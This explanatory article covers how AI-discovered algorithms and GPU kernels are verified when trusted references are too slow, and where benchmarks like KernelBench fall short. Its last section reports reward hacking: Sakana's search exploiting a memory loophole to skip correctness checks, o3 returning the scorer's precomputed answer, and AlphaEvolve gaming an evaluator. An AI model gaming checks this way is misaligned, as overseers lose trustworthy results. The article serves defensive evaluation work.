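# Verifying AI-Discovered Algorithms When the Trusted Reference Is Too Slow to Run at Scale

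## How AI discovers algorithms, and why the reference is too slow

Automated algorithm discovery uses computer search to find programs that do a known job faster or better than the programs people have written. In recent systems, a large language model (LLM) edits source code, and ordinary software runs and scores each edited version. These searches have produced faster code for data centres and AI training, new constructions in mathematics, and more efficient circuits for quantum computers. Someone must still establish that the new program is correct. The obvious way is to run an older, trusted program on the same inputs and compare the answers. Often the trusted program is too slow on the inputs that matter, which is usually why people wanted a new program.

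*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) traces the automated discovery of algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers began to enumerate programs systematically in search of faster ones. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system from 2022, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find schemes for multiplying matrices. AlphaDev, from 2023, applied reinforcement learning to short sorting routines built from individual processor instructions. FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model to edit code and evolved single Python functions of ten or twenty lines. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025)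 note in a later update to their post that Google Cloud made it generally available in July 2026.

### The discovery loop

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies two pieces of code. One is an initial program, with comments marking the blocks that the system may change. The other is an *evaluator*, the code that scores programs during the search, for correctness and speed (some papers call it the verifier). In AlphaEvolve it is usually a Python function that returns a set of numbers, where higher is better. Novikov and colleagues give the rest in six lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

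1. The controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from those programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model replies with an edit: an exact stretch of the parent's code, and new code to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edit, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
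6. The child goes into the database with its scores, and the next round starts.

Many rounds run at once, and the database keeps some variety alongside the top scorers so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. To save time, the evaluator can work as a cascade, testing each child on small or easy cases first and on harder ones only if it does well. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter final step, in which only top-ranked *correct* programs return to the database. If a faulty program is wrongly judged correct, it becomes a parent, and the model builds later programs on its fault.

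Newer systems constrain the AI less in nearly everything except how its results are checked. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) fix only the problem statement, the checking program and the overall workflow, and let teams of AI agents organise their own search.

### Reference, candidate and equivalence

In one case from the AlphaEvolve white paper, Novikov and colleagues used the system to speed up FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of the central computation in language models. It runs as a *GPU kernel*, a function that thousands of threads execute at once on a graphics processor. The unmodified code served as the *reference*, a slow or simple program that people trust to give the right answer. Each edited version was a *candidate*, a new program that an AI system proposes as a faster replacement. The evaluator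 ran candidate and reference on the same random inputs and compared the outputs. The search produced a kernel that was 32% faster, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

The experts' step was necessary because agreement on random inputs and correctness on all inputs are different claims. What one wants of a candidate C and a reference R is that they be *equivalent on all allowed inputs*:

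C(x) = R(x) for every x in the set of allowed inputs.

The set of allowed inputs is part of the claim, so a search routine that assumes a sorted list may do anything on an unsorted one and still be correct. Requiring identical outputs can also be too strict. Two programs that add the same decimals in a different order can disagree in the last digits, and a route planner may have several shortest routes to choose from. Such cases need a *specification*, a precise statement of what a correct program must compute. For sorting, the specification is that the output is in order and contains exactly the items of the input. A reference is in effect a specification that can be run, and it can have bugs of its own.

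Very often the initial program and the reference are the same thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls the initial program typically naive and non-optimized, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks for input code that is functionally correct but still needs optimization. (This is not a rule of the system. The white paper allows starting functions that just return a constant, and those are no use as a reference.)

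A good deal of AI-discovered code doesn't need a trusted reference, either because it can't give a wrong answer or because its output can be checked directly. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, but the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but breaks nothing. Another search chose how to divide a large matrix multiplication into tiles without changing the arithmetic. In much of the mathematical work, if the program prints a graph, the evaluator can check the graph, and nobody needs to trust the code. Verification becomes difficult when the program itself is the product and nobody will check its answers in use.

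### Why the reference cannot cover realistic inputs

People tend to say simply that the reference is "too slow", which runs together three situations with different remedies.

**The reference's running time may grow exponentially with input size.** Consider choosing the most valuable selection from n items to pack in a bag with a weight limit. The simplest reference tries all 2^n selections, since each item is either in or out, and the program is short enough that a reader can see it is correct. At a billion selections a second, it would take about a second for 30 items and more than 36 years for 60.

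| Items (n) | Selections (2^n) | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 1 second |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.15 quintillion | about 36 years |

Better hardware helps little, because a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only ten items to the input that can be handled in the same time. A thousand such machines in parallel would cut the time for n = 60 to 13 days, but at n = 70 it would be back to about 36 years. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) encountered similar growth in a graph problem and report that the sizes they reached depended directly on how fast they could check a construction.

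**Running the slow reference may be practical once, but not for thousands of candidates.** FunSearch needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, since a run drew millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov and colleagues put the feasible limit at around 100 compute-hours per candidate. At that limit, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each evolved program ran for about five hours on one GPU before it returned a number, so a thousand of them would occupy that GPU for seven months. The search used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and a separate step rigorously checked the solution it produced in exact fractions.

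If the test inputs stay the same, the evaluator can run the reference once, store its answers, and compare each candidate's output with them. This makes a reference that needs an hour per input much less of a problem. But it doesn't work when the evaluator draws fresh inputs for each candidate, a sensible precaution against programs that merely reproduce stored answers. It also fails when each candidate produces a new construction that needs its own check, because nobody can compute the verdict before the construction exists.

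**No machine may exist that can run the reference.** Quantum algorithms are the clear example. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that testing a quantum circuit directly can take either a simulation that needs exponential computing resources on an ordinary computer or a large, fully working quantum processor. Shirobokov and colleagues search for programs that no current ordinary or quantum computer can test. In such cases, neither the candidate nor the reference can run at the intended size, so the candidate has to be checked against the specification instead.

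Each case needs a different remedy. If the reference can be run once at full size, it makes sense to use fast tests during the search and save the full run for the winner. If the time and money it needs grow explosively with n, it becomes impractical after n increases by only a few, so the options are to argue from small sizes to large ones or to find a check that doesn't use the reference. If there is no machine to run on, the only option at full size is to reason about the program's text.

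### All values at one size, or all sizes

An input has a size (the number of items, the dimensions of a matrix) and it has values (the actual weights, the actual entries). A claim of correctness can cover all the values at one size, or it can cover all sizes, and the second is much stronger. If X_n stands for the allowed inputs of size n, the two claims are:

- one size: for a fixed n, C(x) = R(x) for every x in X_n;
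- all sizes: for every n, C(x) = R(x) for every x in X_n.

Testing establishes neither in general, because it shows only that C(x) = R(x) for the inputs x on which someone ran both programs. Sometimes it is possible to test every input. A function of a single 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and testing them all at a billion per second takes under five seconds. A function of two such numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at the same rate takes 585 years. Exhaustive testing can therefore be infeasible even for one small, fixed n.

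A claim that an algorithm is correct at one input size is sometimes enough. Engineers often build a GPU kernel for arrays of a single shape because the model that uses it has no other. AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention search worked on one model's configuration, so "all possible inputs" there most naturally means all values at that configuration. A one-size claim would be far too weak for a sorting routine in a public library.

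The gap between these claims in practice is clearest in mathematics. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve in two ways on a collection of 67 problems. In "search mode" it looked for the best object at one fixed size, such as a packing of 11 shapes. In "generalizer mode" it had to write a program that worked for any n, and the evaluator scored it on a range of values of n. Even in generalizer mode, a good score shows only that the program did well on the values tested.

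One of their problems concerned Kakeya sets, which are collections of points in a finite geometry that contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make these sets small. Each geometry is built from a prime number p, which sets its size. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions that did well on many large primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size of the set, with a proof, and the team compared the formula with the computed sizes at several primes. They said the match gave them some confidence. They were certain only after a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a *proof assistant* whose small trusted core checks every step. The proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Proofs were worth having because a construction that does well on small primes may not do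 well in general. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and slightly improved on it, but through tricks that happen to work well for small primes.

A finite check can still support a claim about all sizes if a theorem connects the two. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) call this "lifting" in *AI as a research partner*. They start with an existing proof about problems of every size that depends on one small finite structure. AlphaEvolve finds a better structure, and the rest of the proof extends the improvement to every n. The computer only has to check the small structure, because people proved the theorem separately.

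### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an incorrect program, and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one. Comparing outputs on test inputs is complete when the reference is right and the comparison allows for rounding and ties, since a correct candidate then passes every test. It is not sound, because a candidate can be wrong on an input that nobody tried. A checker that requires a formal proof is sound, provided the specification matches what people intended, but it is incomplete because it rejects every correct program for which nobody has found a proof.

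For a finite set of inputs and programs that always halt, a checker can be both sound and complete by trying every input, but this is the 36-year brute-force test again. For arbitrary programs and inputs of unlimited size, computability theory rules out any checker that is sound, complete and certain to finish, so every practical method has some limitation. Some methods accept only programs of a restricted form. Others sometimes return "don't know", which a cautious user has to treat as a rejection.

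In a search, an unsound checker does more harm than an incomplete one. An incomplete checker loses some speedups, but the model will propose others. If an unsound checker passes one faulty program in a thousand, a search that generates five thousand faulty programs will accept about five of them. Soundness is always relative to a claim, so a checker that is sound for 64-by-64 matrices may establish nothing about 65-by-65 matrices.

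### Methods that do without a full-size reference

*Differential testing* runs the candidate and the reference on the same inputs, small enough for both, and compares the outputs. If the reference is too slow for the sizes that need testing, a faster reference can be built, checked against the slow one on small inputs, and then used on larger ones. Some problems allow a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer at full size without recomputing it. For some algorithms, including matrix multiplication schemes, checking a finite list of algebraic identities establishes correctness at every size. *Translation validation* proves that one particular transformation of a program preserved its behavior. *Equivalence checking* decides whether two programs, however they were produced, give the same output on every allowed input. A machine-checked proof, written in a proof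 assistant such as Lean or Rocq, establishes that a program meets its specification, and it can cover all input sizes and programs that no existing computer can run.

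## Testing against the reference on small inputs

Differential testing is the easiest way to check a candidate, and it is often the only check. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that people commonly accept AI-written GPU code after a few such tests.

A single test takes four steps:

1. Choose an input, which means a size and values to fill it. The values usually come from a random generator with a recorded seed, so that anyone can repeat a failure.
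2. Run the reference on the input and keep the output.
3. Run the candidate on an identical copy.
4. Compare the two outputs and reject the candidate if they differ.

When the outputs are whole numbers or text, step 4 can require an exact match. With decimals it needs a *tolerance*, the numerical difference that the test accepts as rounding error. The usual rule accepts a candidate's value c against a reference value r if

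|c − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|,

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance in proportion to the expected value.

The best-studied example of this practice is KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU programming tasks from Stanford. Each task gives a language model a short reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asks for a faster kernel that computes the same thing. The original check uses five random inputs of one fixed *shape* (the dimensions of the arrays), with atol and rtol set to 0.01. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, point out that the first task asks for square matrix multiplication but the tests cover only matrices of side 4,096. PyTorch is fast enough that the benchmark could have tested other sizes, but a slow reference would limit which sizes a tester could use.

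### What N passing tests establish

Suppose the candidate gives wrong answers on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator produces. Each independent test passes with probability 1 − p, so N tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of N straight passes satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If N tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. A thousand passes give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes three million passes. This approximation is too rough for KernelBench's five tests, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%.

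This is less of a problem than it sounds, because one test of a matrix kernel compares millions of output cells, and many faults corrupt a large share of them. One test is enough to catch a fault that appears on every input. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a later benchmark with the same five inputs and the same tolerance, concluded from its own trials that a few tests are generally enough.

The bound is weaker for a search than for a single program. A faulty candidate with a failure rate of 3/N still passes all N tests about one time in twenty, so a search that tries many such candidates may find one that passes by chance.

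A passing result on random tests holds only for the distribution that the generator draws from. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) describes KernelBench tasks whose random inputs all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a kernel leaves out a ReLU applied directly to these inputs, its outputs are still correct, and testing with more random seeds will never reveal the omission.

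*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports 600 wrong kernels among 6,988 AI-written ones that had passed differential testing. One of these kernels should add up 64 numbers but stops a loop one step early and adds only 32. The next operation, GELU, returns almost exactly zero for any strongly negative number. On KernelBench's random inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both strongly negative, so GELU turns both into nearly zero. The half sum would have to exceed about −2.7 for the difference to exceed the test's tolerance, and in 400,000 sampled output positions it never exceeded −3.7. Inputs with larger positive values would expose the fault.

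Input size is part of the test distribution too. If the generator never produces an input longer than 100, a program that is correct up to that length but fails on every longer input has a failure rate of zero on that distribution. The 3/N bound still holds, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to run the program at n = 1,000.

### Errors that depend on size

Tests on small inputs can miss integer overflow, which occurs only above a certain size. A program that stores an n-by-n matrix as one long row finds each cell by its position, from 0 to n² − 1. Many programs keep that position in a signed 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. At n = 46,340 the matrix has 2,147,395,600 cells, and every position fits. At n = 46,341 it has 2,147,488,281 cells, and the last 4,633 positions are too large. On typical hardware they wrap around to large negative numbers, so the program reads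 or writes memory outside the matrix. Tests up to n = 46,340 can't detect this bug. Comparing the program with the reference at n = 46,341 would expose it, but a reference that uses a simple triple loop needs about 200 trillion operations at that size, or 55 hours at a billion per second.

Partial blocks cause errors at much smaller sizes. GPU kernels usually divide an array into blocks of fixed length, and an array whose length is not a multiple of the block length leaves a partial block at the edge. Martínez and Sorensen print a textbook matrix multiplication that assigns one thread to each output cell and launches threads in groups of 1,024. The number of groups is the number of cells divided by 1,024, rounded down, so for square matrices the kernel is correct only if the side is a multiple of 32. It works at 4,096, the side KernelBench uses. At 4,097 the output has 16,785,409 cells, and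 the threads compute all but the last. At 31 there are fewer than 1,024 cells, so the kernel launches no threads.

Some checkers would accept the result even at 4,097. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents write kernels. Its checker passes a kernel if the fraction of output cells with an error above some threshold is no larger than that same threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, a kernel could get more than 16,000 cells of that matrix wrong and still pass.

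Other programs use one method for small inputs and another for large ones. Fast matrix multiplication schemes typically switch to ordinary loops below some cutoff, because their overhead outweighs their savings there. If the cutoff is 64 and the reference is too slow to run above 40, every test compares the reference with the ordinary loops, and the tests never run the new algorithm.

### The case for small tests

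Software engineers often defend small tests with the *small scope hypothesis*, which holds that most bugs show up on some small input. They reason that a loop does the same thing on its thousandth pass as on its third, so if the loop body is wrong, three passes are usually enough to show it. Small inputs also allow exhaustive testing. A tester can run a sorting routine on all 46,233 orderings of one to eight distinct items in well under a second, which is more informative than running it on a few random lists of a million items.

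Large tests can even hide bugs. KernelBench's softmax task turns each row of 393,216 numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. With inputs between 0 and 1, no fraction can exceed about 0.000007, but a newer version of the checker allows an error of 0.0001. Martínez and Sorensen found that this version accepts a kernel that skips half the output positions and another that returns only zeros. On a row of ten numbers, the fractions would average 0.1, and both kernels would fail.

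Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) compared ways of choosing inputs on 10 faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. It ran each method eight times on every kernel. Using 1, 3 and 7 as the main dimension exposed the fault in 62 of 80 runs on faulty kernels (78%), compared with 51 of 80 (64%) for 128, 256 and 512. Neither choice caused a correct kernel to be rejected.

The difference came largely from two softmax kernels with a leftover-tile bug that tests at the larger sizes never caught. Softmax divides e^x for each entry by the sum of e^x over the row. If a row of three sits in a block of four, the kernel must fill the spare slot with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum. One of the faulty kernels fills it with 0, which adds 1 because e^0 = 1. For a row of three zeros, that kernel returns 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. Rows of length 128, 256 or 512 leave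 no spare slots, so the bug has no effect on them.

But one of Sarkar's faulty kernels was harder to catch at small sizes. Attention, the computation that FlashAttention speeds up, divides certain scores by the square root of a dimension D. The kernel omits this division, which makes no difference when D = 1. Tests at small sizes exposed the fault in a quarter of the runs, and tests at a mix of small and large sizes exposed it in half.

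The hypothesis fails more seriously when a constant in the program or the machine sets the size at which behaviour changes, such as the width of an integer or a cutoff between two methods. The tests then need inputs beyond that size, which a reference with exponential running time may never be able to handle. The hypothesis also fails for rounding errors that build up over a long sum, and it is unreliable for *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory without an agreed order and at least one writes. Du and colleagues suggest that small, evenly divided workloads rarely produce the timing that exposes a race.

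### How many accepted kernels are wrong

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), Sarkar tested the usual check, which runs a kernel at one fixed shape, on 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct and nine had deliberate mistakes of a kind that language models make, such as a missing square root or overwriting a running total instead of adding to it. The check passed all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar then tried 30 inputs per kernel and number format, with sizes that included awkward values such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025, and compared the results with a reference in 64-bit arithmetic. This caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all fifteen correct ones. An enlarged set of 26 kernels gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU. Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment shows which mistakes can slip through, but not how often models make them.

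Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, looked at kernels that models had actually written. They took a public collection of 8,920 generation records, selected relevant types of operation, and kept the kernels for which the collection recorded a speedup. After they removed kernels that their tools could not test, 2,638 remained. The collection has no separate field for correctness, so they treated a recorded speedup as evidence that its own pipeline had accepted the kernel. Their verifier has twelve tests:

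| Test | What a correct kernel must do |
|---|---|
| Varied values | match the reference on random, zero, huge and tiny inputs, and on long sequences |
| Gradients | give correct derivatives, which training needs |
| Shapes | work at other batch sizes, lengths and widths |
| Reordered sums | stay within a rounding bound that grows with the square root of the number of terms |
| Repeatability | return identical bytes in five runs, in memory that later calls do not overwrite |
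| Difficult sums | stay accurate on inputs that expose a bad order of addition |
| Number formats | work in 32-bit and two 16-bit formats |
| Running totals | keep a 32-bit total even when the inputs have 16 bits |
| NaN and infinity | return them exactly where the reference does |
| Tiniest numbers | treat numbers near the bottom of the format's range as the reference does |
| Device | leave the output on the device that held the input |
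| Hardware limits | fit the GPU's registers and memory |

The gradient and hardware tests did not apply to this collection, which left ten tests. Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one test, and 39.5% (1,043) would have failed at any tolerance. Shah and Shrestha also ran their copy of KernelBench's original check on the same kernels. 1,487 kernels passed that check but failed the verifier, while only 14 did the reverse. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's check and failed the verifier.

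The 39.5% depends heavily on the test for NaN and infinity, which 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. PyTorch normally carries it through to the output, where somebody can notice it, but the failing kernels typically returned an ordinary number. Without this test, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% falls to 42.9%, so the higher figures hold only if NaN and infinity are allowed inputs. Shah and Shrestha argue that they are, because each kernel is meant as a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module that handles them. A team that knows its data never contains a NaN could reasonably disagree. The shape test is more relevant to extrapolating from small tests, and 18.1% of the kernels eligible for it failed at another shape.

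A verifier this strict might reject everything, so Shah and Shrestha checked it in several ways. It rejected 19 kernels they had broken on purpose and passed the correct version. It also passed seven of their own kernels, but they had used six of these to set the tolerances, and one passed only after the verifier exposed a missing check in their code. They measured how large an error each tolerance would let through. They also ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels, and its verdicts matched their copy's for 98.5% of them.

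They then examined by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench had accepted and the verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be plainly broken, 8 to be wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the 1,487 disagreements are not clear-cut bugs. In a second collection of 213 kernels written directly in CUDA (Nvidia's GPU programming language), 20.2% failed for reasons other than numerical precision. Most of those failed at a shape their makers had not tested, and only one gave wrong values at the tested shape.

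*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often hard-code shortcuts for particular input values, so it added hidden tests and a stricter tolerance. Du and colleagues reimplemented these tests from the released code. The tests multiply each task's inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1 and set the tolerance to 0.001, but never change the inputs' shape. Under the new rules, the headline speed dropped from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. *KernelBench-Verified* also compares kernels with a faster PyTorch setting, so wrong kernels probably explain only part of the drop.

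To measure how much such changes help, Du and colleagues made thousands of small, deliberate faults in correct kernels. They kept 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's original check missed 16.9% of them:

| Type of fault | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic (a plus for a minus) | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 14.4% |
| Boundaries and leftover tiles | 22.9% |
| Synchronization between threads | 27.8% |
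| Numerical precision | 78.6% |

On a larger set that included whole neural networks, the *KernelBench-Verified* tests caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than the original check. The new inputs accounted for 4.0 points and the stricter tolerance for 4.5. Rescaling cannot expose a leftover-tile fault when the shape has no leftovers. These percentages are for faults generated by fixed rules, and models may make different mistakes.

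### Better inputs and better references

Varying the input shape is the easiest improvement. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests combinations of shape, number format, memory layout and operation settings. When the reference is slow, testers need to choose sizes more carefully. It makes sense to read the constants in the candidate's code and test just below, at and just above each one. For a block length of 32, those sizes are 31, 32 and 33. Sizes 1 and 2 are also worth adding because they take almost no time to run.

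Varying the input values also helps, but extreme values can make a test reject correct kernels. *KernelBenchX* (2026) multiplies about one input number in a thousand by 50. *RESOLVE* (2026) uses ten families of inputs, including mostly empty arrays and numbers that nearly cancel. When Sarkar mixed in extreme values, NaN and infinity, the tests exposed 99% of the planted faults but also rejected correct kernels in 94% of runs, because the checker counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference produced the same one. Du and colleagues found that very large inputs of mixed sign can push a correct kernel past the tolerance through rounding alone, so a tester has to confirm that known correct kernels pass on an input before using it to reject others. Two well-chosen inputs per task caught 98.0% of the faults in their study, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random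 inputs. Two inputs still caught 94.8% of faults that had not been used to choose them.

A higher-precision reference reduces the doubt about what tolerance to use. If candidate and reference both use 32-bit arithmetic, a small difference between them may come from error in either one. A 64-bit reference is usually much closer to the exact answer, so the tester can allow less error. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks where the official 32-bit reference differs from its 64-bit version by more than the benchmark's tolerance, so passing or failing those tasks doesn't show whether a kernel is correct. However, the extra precision makes a slow reference even slower.

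Stronger tests don't have to run on every candidate. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system that improves kernels over a long search, runs the benchmark's official test on every candidate. It then retests nearly all new record-holders on extreme values and at other sizes, including larger ones. Of those retested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. Shah and Shrestha found a far higher failure rate, though with different kernels and tests.

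All of this assumes that a reference exists. In 2023, when models were much weaker, *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) had a language model write one. It asked the model for a program that solves a programming problem by trying every possibility, ignoring speed, and then compared faster candidates with that program on random inputs. This works because brute-force programs are easier to write correctly than efficient ones. On problems from the practice site LeetCode, ChatGPT wrote a correct brute-force solution 88.5% of the time and a correct efficient one 41.2% of the time. On harder competition problems, the rates were 72.0% and 7.9%. Using the generated references to choose which program to submit made the older model Codex eight times as likely to solve a competition problem with a single submission.

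The references' verdicts agreed with the official judge's only 75% of the time. Some references were wrong, and the tests were small. The system limited each input variable to a length of 10 and skipped any input on which the reference timed out, so it could not detect faults that appear only at greater lengths. If the same model writes both programs, it can also misread the problem the same way in each, and the programs will then agree on every test even though both are wrong.

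## How the search for speed exploits gaps in the tests

A discovery search generates thousands of programs, discards those that the evaluator rejects and ranks the rest by speed. Skipping part of the computation is one of the easiest ways to make a program faster. If the evaluator misses the omission, the faulty program outscores the correct ones and the search keeps it. Whether a test covers a programmer's mistake is largely a matter of luck, but the search selects for faults that increase speed and escape the tests. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for raising a score without doing the job that the score is meant to measure.

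### Why the winner is more likely to be wrong

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate programs, of which 6,000 are correct and 4,000 are wrong. The tests pass all the correct ones and 40 (1%) of the wrong ones. A user who picked a passing program at random would get a wrong one about once in 150 tries. But the user takes the fastest one, which will be wrong if the 40 wrong programs run faster than the correct ones because they skip work.

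Stricter tests help less than one might expect. If the tests miss each wrong candidate independently with probability q, the chance that they catch all 4,000 is

(1 − q)^4000 ≈ e^(−4000q).

With q at 0.1%, that chance is under 2%. The tests could miss only about one wrong program in 400,000 if the chance of even one passing is to stay below 1%.

Many faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, don't make a program faster, so the example is too pessimistic in that respect. But it is too optimistic about how faults spread. Later candidates can inherit a shortcut from a faulty parent, so the share of faulty programs may grow as the search runs.

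*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured something close to this by comparing AI agents' scores on tasks whose results they could see with their scores on withheld tasks. In 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations, the visible score improved and the withheld one did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. A correct program tuned too closely to the visible tasks would also count, so these figures are not error rates.

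### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the programs reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Outside users then tried the system, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (TechCrunch, 2025).

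Sakana issued a correction within days. In the statement, which Halfacree quotes, the company said its search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. It apologized and said it had closed many of the loopholes.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes a similar failure. The reference runs first and leaves the right answer in GPU memory. The candidate kernel computes nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from the same memory, so it gets the reference's answer and records the kernel as correct and extremely fast.

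Sakana's revised report, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), gives an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the team excluded the contaminated tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times. The team also built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each task with several starting states and input settings, times kernels in more than one way, and checks derivatives as well as outputs.

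### Scores better than the proven optimum

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical searches, where the score measured the quality of a construction instead of its speed. In one problem, the aim was to find how few triangles a graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. The known answer is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each plotted as a point by its share of edges and its share of triangles. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

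The search soon reached an area smaller than the one under the proven optimum. Parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the curve can pass below it. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where these lines cut off as much area as possible.

The team fixed the evaluator with two facts about the true curve. It never falls as the share of edges rises, and its slope is never more than 3. Each graph therefore gives an upper limit on the curve, made of a horizontal line to the left of its point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The area below all these limits can't be smaller than the true area, and with this score the search converged to the right answer. The team caught the original mistake because the optimum was known, but in an open problem the faulty score would have looked like a discovery.

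Other gaps came from approximation. An evaluator may check that a function is never negative only at a grid of points, so a search can find a function that dips below zero between them. For one such problem, the team tried both a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, the search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube.

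### Sizes withheld from the search

In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the solver must find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n-by-n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to write a program that works for every n, but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for all the perfect squares tested. When the team ran one of them on other values of n, its results were inconsistent.

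Here a few withheld sizes were enough to expose the gap. Withheld tests work because the search can't select for results it never receives. They also restore the 3/N bound from the previous section, provided the team chooses the candidate before it draws the test inputs. If the team restarts the search whenever a winner fails, the process gradually starts selecting for candidates that pass the withheld tests. Withheld tests also need to differ from the visible tests in kind, not just in their random seeds.

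Testing on withheld sizes can reveal lost speed as well as wrong answers. Lange and colleagues ran their optimized kernels on shapes that the search had not used. Two simple kernels lost performance, but a more complex one from an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

Sometimes every size that anyone can test is too small. Another AlphaEvolve problem was to find N numbers that produce few distinct sums and few distinct products in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. With primes near a billion, the search slightly beat a bound of N^1.5. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that this was an artifact of small N, because the advantage depended on log log N, which grows extremely slowly. The value of log log N is 2.3 at their N of about 32,000 and only 5.4 at N = 10^100. Testing on a few larger primes withheld from the search would probably not have exposed the problem.

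### Keeping the candidate away from the answer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to write a fast kernel, wrote a program that returned the answer the scoring code had already computed. Varying the inputs doesn't catch this, because the copied answer is correct for every input.

The evaluator has to separate the two programs. It can run the candidate first, in a separate process, and copy the output elsewhere before the reference starts. If it uses stored reference answers, it should keep them where the candidate has no permission to read them. This blocks one exploit, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that after it patches known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends that people inspect any high-scoring program.

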